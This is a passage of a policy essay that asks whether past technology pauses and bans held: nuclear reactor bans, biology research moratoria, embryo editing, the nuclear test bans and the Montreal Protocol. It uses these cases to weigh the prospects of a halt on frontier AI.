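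Switzerland bans new reactors but lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe, so the ban has not forced any to close. On June 18, 2026, parliament voted to lift the ban in response to a popular initiative whose supporters warn of blackouts (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). Under Swiss law, 50,000 signatures are enough to force a referendum on such a change, and the same rule made the ban hard to pass. Opponents of lifting the ban handed in more than 131,800 (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026). Voters will decide on February 28, 2027 whether to keep it (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*).

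Taiwan reversed its policy fastest. The Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026), while its rival, the Kuomintang, built all six of the island's reactors. After the Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016, the government let each reactor close when its 40-year licence ran out. The last one, at the Maanshan plant, shut in May 2025. That month the legislature, where the opposition had a majority, changed the law to let operators extend the 40-year licences.

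Most voters in an August 2025 referendum supported restarting Taiwan's Maanshan nuclear plant, but turnout was too low for the measure to pass. Then war drove up world fuel prices. By the end of August 2026, the state utility Taipower had spent over NT$70 billion (US$2.15 billion) more on natural gas than it would have at prewar prices. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) describes business groups pressing the government to restart the reactors sooner. The nuclear regulator finished reviewing Taipower's restart plan in September, according to *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

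On November 28, about 62 percent of Taiwanese voters supported a return to nuclear power in a second referendum, according to the preliminary count in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The ballot question included a promise to "revitalise the economy", which probably helped. The Maanshan plant cannot restart before 2028 because safety inspections will take at least a year and a half, according to Times of Suriname's *Taiwan stukje dichter bij de herstart van kerncentrale*.

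Several US states had copied California's approach or required voters to approve each new plant. Wisconsin repealed its restriction in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023, and its legislature voted in October 2025 to allow large ones too. California, Oregon and Minnesota still had their restrictions at the start of 2026. None of the states that lifted their restrictions has opened a new power reactor yet.

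Governments adopted these bans in large part because of accidents abroad, and fuel crises abroad were a major reason they later reversed them. New evidence about reactor safety played a smaller part in both decisions. The surviving bans are mostly in places that never depended on nuclear power or had already closed their last plant. In Australia, which has plenty of coal, voters in 2025 rejected an opposition that had campaigned to build seven nuclear plants.

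### The American slowdown

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its utilities almost stopped building reactors. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger uses this precedent to answer writers who think that a long halt on AI would require a worldwide police state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding rules until new plants were uneconomical, while the rest of society carried on. Heninger writes that people in 1978 would have been astonished to learn that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, and might have assumed that only a war or a police state could cause that.

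The dates exaggerate the gap, as Heninger concedes in a footnote, because they run from the start of work on one reactor to the completion of another. Work on the later one, Vogtle 3 in Georgia, began in 2013, and a Tennessee reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016. Dozens of reactors already under construction in 1978 also opened over the next decade or so. Nuclear power has supplied about 20 percent of US electricity since the late 1980s, though the government predicted in 1973 that its share would reach 55.8 percent by 2000. Existing reactors kept running and half-built ones often opened, but utilities stopped ordering more.

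Regulation explains only part of that change. Demand for electricity had been growing about 7 percent a year, but after the oil crisis of 1973 it grew less than half as fast. High interest rates made slow projects very expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1975 and 1978, the years just before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They also cancelled coal plants in the same period, which nuclear rules cannot explain. After the accident, the commission did raise builders' costs by requiring changes to partly built plants, and every year of delay added interest.

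A later attempt at a revival gives a cleaner test. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed fourteen new reactors. Utilities completed two, both at Vogtle, for more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. They abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never started building the other ten. Cheap natural gas and flat electricity demand had removed the reason to build. Heninger could reply, probably correctly, that safety rules are a large part of why reactors cost so much, and that a licence does not make the rules cheaper to follow. But companies would have accepted the cost if the alternatives had been more expensive.

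Heninger also thinks that American rules held back nuclear research in other countries. He notes that two of China's newest reactors follow designs that the United States and Germany tested in the 1960s. The American slowdown may have reduced innovation, but it did not stop other countries from building reactors. France built most of its reactors after 1978, and dozens were under construction in Asia when Grist covered the German study in 2020.

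The American case supports Heninger's claim that an industry can stall for decades under ordinary institutions. It is weaker evidence that regulation can do this alone, because high construction costs and weak demand also discouraged new reactors, and utilities could generate electricity from coal or gas instead. Demand has since returned, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. Developers of frontier AI expect very large profits and have no cheaper substitute, so a halt on their work would have to rely far more on regulation.

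## Have pauses on risky biological research held?

Pauses on risky biological research have mostly held among the scientists who agreed to them. Molecular biologists kept to a voluntary halt on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and leading flu researchers kept to one of their own in 2012. The best-known breach came in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. A laboratory is much easier to hide than a nuclear power station, so these pauses depended less on inspection than on scientists' need for grants, publications and the good opinion of their colleagues, and they did little to restrain people who could do without those things.

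### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1972 biologists published the first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The technique promised large advances in medicine, but it alarmed some of the people using it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes one fear, that a modified microbe could escape from a laboratory and cause cancer in people. Another was that somebody would deliberately misuse the technique.

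The organisers of a scientific conference took these worries to the US National Academy of Sciences in 1973, and the academy set up a committee of about a dozen eminent scientists under the biochemist Paul Berg. In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment until the hazards were better understood or could be adequately contained. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write safety guidelines.

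The promised international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five scientists from the Soviet Union. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions graded by risk, many of them borrowed from laboratories that already handled infectious microbes. Two kinds of experiment stayed off limits because no available precaution seemed good enough. A minority strongly opposed relaxing the halt, and Berg later recalled that some scientists and officials thought the research "was flirting with disaster".

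NIH issued its guidelines in 1976. Its director had insisted on public hearings, although many scientists doubted their value. Herzog and Parson explain that NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations because it could issue them faster and change them more easily. It began revising them within months. The guidelines applied only to researchers with federal funding, but most private biotechnology firms adopted them anyway, partly because Congress was considering bills with tighter rules.

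The original halt lasted about seven months, but the guidelines are still in force. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposes to replace them with a policy on all biohazards. The new policy would have the same legal basis as the guidelines, as a condition of funding that applies only to institutions NIH supports, according to an NIH comparison (2026).

### Why the biologists complied

Berg's committee could not punish anyone, but Herzog and Parson give two reasons why scientists complied. Many thought caution was right when the danger was uncertain and possibly severe, and all of them had an interest in acting before outsiders imposed clumsier rules. Because everyone stopped at once, nobody who paused risked a rival publishing first. Complying also required little sacrifice, since the halt covered only two types of experiment and its organisers had already promised a meeting to reconsider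 it.

Scientists' need to publish probably helped as well. A biologist who secretly ran a forbidden experiment would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing them would have revealed the breach to journal editors and grant committees. This kind of detection needs no funding or inspectors, but it works only on people who want public credit. Companies and weapons programmes can benefit from results they never publish. The Soviet Union was running a secret weapons programme when its delegates at Asilomar joined the consensus and praised "an undivided scientific community".

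Vermeer quotes Berg as saying that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" the moratorium. Berg had led the committee that asked for it, and nobody checked whether laboratories complied. The claim is still believable for university research, because a breach that produced an interesting result would have been hard to keep secret for fifty years.

### The flu researchers' pause

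*Gain-of-function research* changes an organism so that it acquires a new or enhanced ability. Most of it is harmless. The controversial part involves pathogens that might start a pandemic if made more contagious or deadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), some scientists defend this work because it could show how viruses evolve and so improve treatments and surveillance.

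In 2011, research groups in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had modified a dangerous bird flu virus, H5N1, so that it could pass between mammals. US and Dutch authorities first tried to limit publication, but both papers appeared in 2012. A Dutch court later upheld a requirement that such research have an export permit. The experiments were already done when authorities tried to limit publication, so limits could at best have made them harder to copy.

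Thirty-nine leading flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause on this kind of H5N1 research in January 2012 and extended it indefinitely in March. Berg's committee had asked for time to assess the hazards, whereas the flu researchers wanted time "to explain the public health benefits of this work", to describe their precautions and to let governments review their policies. In setting the first of those aims, they assumed that the research was worth doing, which their critics disputed.

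The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 and said they would resume work in countries that had approved guidelines. The risk assessment NIH had called for was unfinished, and most governments had no specific rules. The US government published two new policy documents in February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. One critic wrote in *Nature* that many flu scientists had "engaged in an academic exercise of self-justification". A past president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, thought lifting the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it.

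### Accepted rules and lost trust

Herzog and Parson contrast the two voluntary pauses, both led by scientists and meant to manage risk. The DNA pause ended with cautious rules that won enough support for the research to resume. The flu pause left outsiders more worried, because a few insiders had dominated the debate and the controls looked permissive. The flu researchers had hoped to reassure the public and keep control of their field, but less than two years later the government imposed a broader moratorium.

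The contrast is persuasive, but a difference in the hazards weakens it. Millions of laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA have produced no hazardous incident, so almost any process would look wise in hindsight. The flu researchers had knowingly made a dangerous virus more transmissible, and in 2014 several safety lapses came to light at US federal laboratories that were supposed to be secure. A more open process in 2012 would have helped the flu researchers, but it could not have protected them from the effect of that news.

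Even so, it matters who decides that a pause is over. If the leading AI companies announced a pause and later said their own safety work justified ending it, they would invite the same suspicion as the flu researchers did, however good the work was.

Both pauses have also been criticized because the resulting rules addressed accidents but not misuse. Biologists had raised the possibility of misuse in 1973, but the precautions agreed at Asilomar were designed to stop microbes from escaping. They do nothing to stop a researcher who intends harm or a reader who misuses a published result. Herzog and Parson think that even critics of the flu research rely too much on numerical risk assessment, which is poorly suited to assessing deliberate misuse.

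Asilomar's narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, because biologists already knew how to contain microbes but had no comparable method for judging intentions. The omission lasted a long time, but the US policy of 2026 requires a security plan for the riskiest projects it allows. The plan must include cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and notice to journals before a manuscript is submitted.

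### The US funding pauses

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. It affected only about two dozen experiments. Some researchers complained that it also caught routine work on seasonal flu vaccines and hampered the response to an ongoing MERS outbreak. NIH's director, Francis Collins, defended the research while announcing the pause. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes him as saying that such studies help to show which emerging diseases could become pandemics.

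Officials expected the pause to last about a year, but it lasted more than three. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported in December that NIH was lifting the pause and adding an extra layer of review for the riskiest grants. The pause ended after the government met the termination condition by writing a policy.

The second funding pause has been broader and messier. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was complete. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), set a 120-day deadline for that policy. It defined the research by its possible results, such as making a pathogen more harmful or resistant to treatment, whereas the 2014 pause named particular viruses.

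By late July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. At least 22 of the suspended awards were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV. NIH had flagged twelve of these because they could potentially make the bacterium resistant to treatment. The group replied that most of the suspended studies examined how tuberculosis already resists drugs and evades the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. The group is not neutral, since it wants the funding restored, but it also cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's own reviewers had judged them safe.

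The order allowed some exceptions, which agencies were supposed to report to the White House. NIH (2025) told grant holders that it would not accept requests for exceptions. It also gave them until June 30 to check their own projects for research that met the definition but that NIH had missed.

The government missed its September 2025 deadline (Reason, 2025) and did not release the policy until July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. The policy turns part of the pause into a ban by ending government funding for any research that the government classes as dangerous gain-of-function (United States Government, 2026). Research that might fall into that class can get funding if a new independent review body finds that it doesn't.

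Even after that, the suspension continues until the review body exists and each funding agency has issued its own guidance. The policy allows 120 days for that guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Researchers with suspended grants are waiting for administrative steps, much as embryo researchers did after their ethics board lapsed in 1980, though this time the policy sets dates.

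Many microbiologists think the new definition is too broad. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of banning the work. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

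The 2014 pause was easier to apply because anyone could tell whether a grant involved influenza, SARS or MERS, but it did not cover other pathogens. The current definition covers unlisted pathogens, but it requires officials to predict what an experiment will produce. The Sanders-Casar bill on superintelligence contains both kinds of rule, with a compute threshold that resembles the 2014 list and a set of dangerous traits that resembles the current definition.

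### Money as the means of enforcement

Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposed project falls under the 2026 policy. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its current grants and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science funding, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the university's. A large university would lose far more from that penalty than it could gain from a single forbidden project, so it has good reason to police its own staff.

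A company that takes no federal money does not face the same threat. The 2014 pause only asked private laboratories to stop. Under the 2026 policy, institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they ever apply for federal money or contracts. Institutions that do take federal money must report risky work even when someone else pays for it. A footnote in the policy acknowledges the critics' main point, that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute.

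Trump's order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, by early November 2025, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. The policy published in July 2026 provides only for a working group to explore the options. A credible threat of legislation, like the one private firms faced in 1976, may be what makes people who don't need grants follow voluntary rules.

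The policy also leaves out purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The policy would still cover anyone who wants federal money to make such a design in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

### Edited embryos

*Heritable editing* changes an embryo's DNA so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. CRISPR-Cas9, a precise gene-editing tool developed by 2013, made it feasible. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium until people agreed on whether it could be done safely and ethically.

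In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first babies from edited embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The experiment broke regulations set by China's health and science ministries, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls the case a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it.

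Like the biologists of 1974, He Jiankui could not get credit for a discovery without revealing it. His work was therefore almost certain to be detected, but only after the births, when no penalty could undo the edit. Only colleagues who heard about the plan earlier had a real chance of preventing it. Peer pressure had worked in the 1970s because biologists had publicly agreed on what to stop and for how long. By 2018 they agreed less, despite having issued many statements, and people who knew about a breach had no obvious place to report it.

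In 2019, scientists responded with another call for a global moratorium. This time many leading researchers thought it unnecessary or unhelpful. The US national academies and the Royal Society in 2020, and the World Health Organization in 2021, declined to recommend one outright. Instead they proposed ways to govern the technology, including criteria for clinical trials. Ethics had become a bigger part of the argument, and better safety data cannot settle whether parents should choose their descendants' genes at all.

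National laws are firmer than the scientific statements. British law forbids placing a genetically altered embryo in a woman, with an exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021. The United States relies on two clauses that Congress renews with the annual budget. One has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos since 1996. The other, first passed in 2015, stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Clinical trials need the FDA's permission, so the second clause is in effect a moratorium that also binds private companies, but it would end if Congress left it out of a single budget.

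Private investors have become interested anyway. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Neither company needs an NIH grant, so the threat of losing NIH funding, which deters universities, has little effect on them. The FDA can keep them from offering the procedure in the United States, but it has no authority over a clinic in a country that doesn't prohibit the procedure.

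Edited embryos also have potential customers, which dangerous viruses mostly do not. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease might pay a foreign clinic to edit their embryos. Most of these couples can already have a healthy child legally by testing several embryos and choosing one without the disease, so demand for an illegal service is probably small for now. Demand could grow if editing could reliably provide traits that a couple can't get by choosing among their own embryos.

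## How were international bans on nuclear tests, ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons policed?

Governments have policed these bans mainly from a distance, because none of the bans has given inspectors a usable right to search a suspect country at short notice. Seismometers on other continents pick up underground nuclear explosions, and air samples from remote islands exposed secret production of a banned gas. Nobody found a comparable way to detect work on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for most of the two decades after it signed the treaty against them. Powerful states also have less to fear from being caught than biologists who broke a research pause, who could lose their grants and reputations.

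### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and fear of fallout turned public opinion in many countries against testing. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States and Britain to do the same.

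That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify a halt. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did the same. All three countries hurried through final tests in September and October, and the moratorium began in November.

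The three governments never agreed on how to run the posts. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, because an underground test can look like a small earthquake. The Soviet Union at first demanded an effective veto over these visits. American negotiators then presented new data suggesting that tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The data turned out to be wrong, but they prolonged the argument, and the moratorium continued without an agreed way to check compliance.

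The testing halt ended during the crisis over West Berlin. On August 30, the White House (1961) condemned the Soviet decision to resume testing, and the first explosion followed on September 1. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, while Time magazine reported about 50 in the series, including a 58-megaton test that was the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks and atmospheric testing the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as all three powers had tested in the atmosphere in the six years before the halt.

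President Kennedy's advisers feared that the Soviet Union had been testing secretly underground throughout the moratorium, but the known Soviet breach was open. Better monitoring of tests would have calmed the advisers, but it would not have stopped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, from resuming them. Watching for test preparations would have been more useful, because a country cannot stage dozens of tests in a few months without planning them well in advance. Kennedy later said that the United States would want inspections for preparations as well as for tests.

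### A treaty without underground tests

Negotiators spent the next two years haggling over how many inspections to allow. The Americans usually asked for 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviets usually offered three. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

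In July 1963 the negotiators agreed to leave out underground tests and finished a treaty in 12 days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Countries can detect such explosions from outside one another's borders, so none had to admit inspectors. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs of Staff had secured commitments to continue testing and improve monitoring.

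The treaty ended atmospheric tests by its three signatories, which was a large gain for public health. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The drafters had made the ban verifiable by exempting underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their programmes underground and made testing there routine.

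### How monitors identify a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests too. It is not in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide detection network. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. Some detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, but evidence of an underground test comes mainly from seismometers and air filters.

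An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that reach seismic stations at different times depending on their distance, so analysts can use the arrival times to work out where and when it happened. The pattern of the waves also helps them distinguish explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. Of the network's 170 planned seismic stations, 50 send data continuously and the other 120 supply it on request to refine the results.

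Most of the test-ban monitoring network's practice has come from North Korean tests. *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) reports that 22 of the network's seismic stations detected the first test in 2006, 59 detected the second in 2009 and 94 detected the third in 2013. The numbers rose because the explosions were larger and more stations were working. In 2013 the network narrowed the location to about 180 square kilometres, and member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea had announced the test.

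Seismic waves cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so the network's stations test the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that forms when atoms split. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks in the rock while other debris stays below, and the wind may carry it thousands of kilometres. The stations pump air through filters for up to a day at a time and measure the radiation from what they collect.

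Analysts can also estimate when a test took place from the ratio of xenon isotopes, because they decay at different rates. Xenon-133 loses half its atoms every 5.25 days, and xenon-131m every 11.8 days. After 55 days, decay alone leaves about 0.07 percent of the first and 4 percent of the second, so the ratio has shifted more than fiftyfold. A station at Takasaki in Japan detected both isotopes 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test. CTBTO (2013) reported that their ratio fitted an event more than 50 days earlier. Analysts then used weather data to trace the air back and found that it could have come from North Korea's test site.

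This second kind of evidence is patchier than the first. Monitors found xenon after the 2006 and 2013 tests but none after the 2009 test, probably because the rock sealed it in. Nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to rule out those sources.

### A norm without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when all 44 states it names, which had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China has not ratified, the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

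Testing has nearly stopped anyway. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the UN's disarmament conference in February 2026 that there were more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions in the fifty years before the treaty opened for signature, or one every nine days, and fewer than a dozen announced in the thirty years since (Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted those later tests, and the last was North Korea's in 2017.

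Herzog and Parson credit this record to moratoria that each country declared for itself. The Soviet Union announced one in 1991, after protests over radiation leaking from a badly run test, and France and the United States followed in 1992. France broke its moratorium in 1995 but soon restored it after international protests. The established nuclear powers also need tests less than they once did, because they can check their existing weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A country building its first bomb cannot substitute these methods for testing, because it lacks the data from earlier tests.

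The current dispute is about explosions too small for the network to identify. The network can reliably detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, on June 22, 2020. An American official put the seismic magnitude at 2.75 (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak to establish their cause from its data alone.

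China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial, which cited Floyd's evidence that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The denial overstates that evidence. An event below the threshold could be an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a nuclear test, so the network's data don't show whether China carried out a test.

A state can also muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, so that less of the shock reaches the rock. This is called decoupling, and the US government believes China did it in 2020. On September 30, 2026, the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise the technique (NNSA, 2026).

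The treaty provides for on-site inspections in disputes like this one. Inspectors could look for radioactive gas and examine the ground, but only once the treaty is in force, and both the accusing and the accused state are among those delaying that. In the meantime, the CTBTO holds practice inspections. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes one in the Namibian desert in autumn 2026, which involved about 250 people and 150 tonnes of equipment and lasted six weeks. One team played the inspectors and another played reluctant hosts from the inspected country. Floyd told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that Russian experts took part (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

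Agreed visits might achieve some of the same result sooner. In October 2026, the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that his order went to a department that does not test nuclear weapons. As of October 9, 2026, no country was openly breaking the treaty, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by the head of a group that supports the treaty. An unproven accusation may do more damage than a small secret test if it gives the United States a reason to test openly and other countries a reason to follow.

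### How the Montreal Protocol works

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined.

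Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998. As the scientific findings grew more alarming and replacements appeared, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list, and the change then binds all parties without further ratification.

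Governments measure a country's "consumption" of ozone-destroying chemicals as production plus imports minus exports, so they can count the chemicals at factories and ports instead of in millions of refrigerators. Relatively few companies made CFCs, which made production easier to control.

Trade rules put pressure on countries outside the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, could not sell CFCs to them either. Restrictions on goods such as refrigerators followed. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. The rules also prevented companies from escaping them by moving their factories to countries that had not joined.

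China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first, because they were just beginning to make refrigerators on a large scale and had done little to damage the ozone layer. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals, and both countries joined the treaty soon afterwards. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages, with each payment depending on proof that output had fallen.

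Substitutes made the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals easier to police. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986 and later sold the replacement gases. Some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesign the process so the boards did not need cleaning.

### The smugglers of the 1990s

A black market formed anyway. Tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and converting one to a new gas cost far more than topping it up. The United States also taxed CFCs to speed up the switch to other gases. In 1995 the tax was $5.35 a pound, or about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder, and smugglers could avoid all of it. Factories in Russia, China and India were still making CFC-12 cheaply, and in China and India this was legal.

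Traders could import recycled CFC-12 with approval, but customs officers could not tell the colourless gas from new CFC-12. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, hid it behind other cargo, or declared it as bound for the Caribbean via Florida and then sold it in the United States. Officials in Miami described the gas as the most valuable contraband after cocaine.

Estimates of CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s ranged from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year worldwide. These figures are rough because investigators had to infer them from gaps in trade records and from prices that were too low for a real shortage. Even the high estimate is only a few percent of the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs produced worldwide each year in the late 1980s.

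Operation Cool Breeze, a joint investigation by American customs, tax and environmental officials, led to dozens of prosecutions. In the largest case, a Florida company called Refrigeration USA had to pay about $37 million in fines and forfeited assets in 1997 for smuggling about 4,000 tons of ozone-destroying chemicals. Tax law greatly helped prosecutors because they did not have to convince jurors that damage to the ozone layer mattered.

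Those cases made smuggling riskier, but two other changes did more to shrink the trade: drivers scrapped their old cars, and foreign donors paid Russia to shut its CFC plants, which it did by the end of 2000. The parties to the protocol also agreed in 1997 to require a licence for every import and export. Demand for CFC-12 fell with each old car scrapped, whereas Indian cotton farmers want herbicide-tolerant seed every year.

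### CFC-11

The most serious known breach of the protocol came later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the protocol prohibited it after 2010, apart from minor exemptions. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly for decades.

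Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly 2 percent of the world's CFC-11 each year. If the amount in the air falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000).

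Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could explain some of the slowdown, and Montzka's team estimated that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half the apparent one. But the team had other evidence of a new source. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, and the gas was reaching an observatory in Hawaii together with industrial pollutants. This pattern pointed to eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam could hardly have increased so suddenly, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

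Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China that summer and found foam makers who openly said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and on a southern Japanese island had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. By combining the spikes with weather models, the team estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

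That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has firmly located the source of the rest, because large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace emissions to a region. Research institutes own the network and set it up to study the atmosphere. The protocol had no monitoring system of its own that would have found the breach.

Chinese officials disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam companies across the country, destroyed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of one foam company for ten months. Two papers in February 2021 reported that global emissions of the gas had already fallen from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the rise, and that emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes, slightly below their level in 2008–2012.

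The response was quick once scientists had published their findings, but by then the illegal production had gone on for about five years. The fund's payments could not have prevented it, because they went to licensed factories in return for closing, and the new gas apparently came from small workshops that the agreement had never covered.

### Biological weapons

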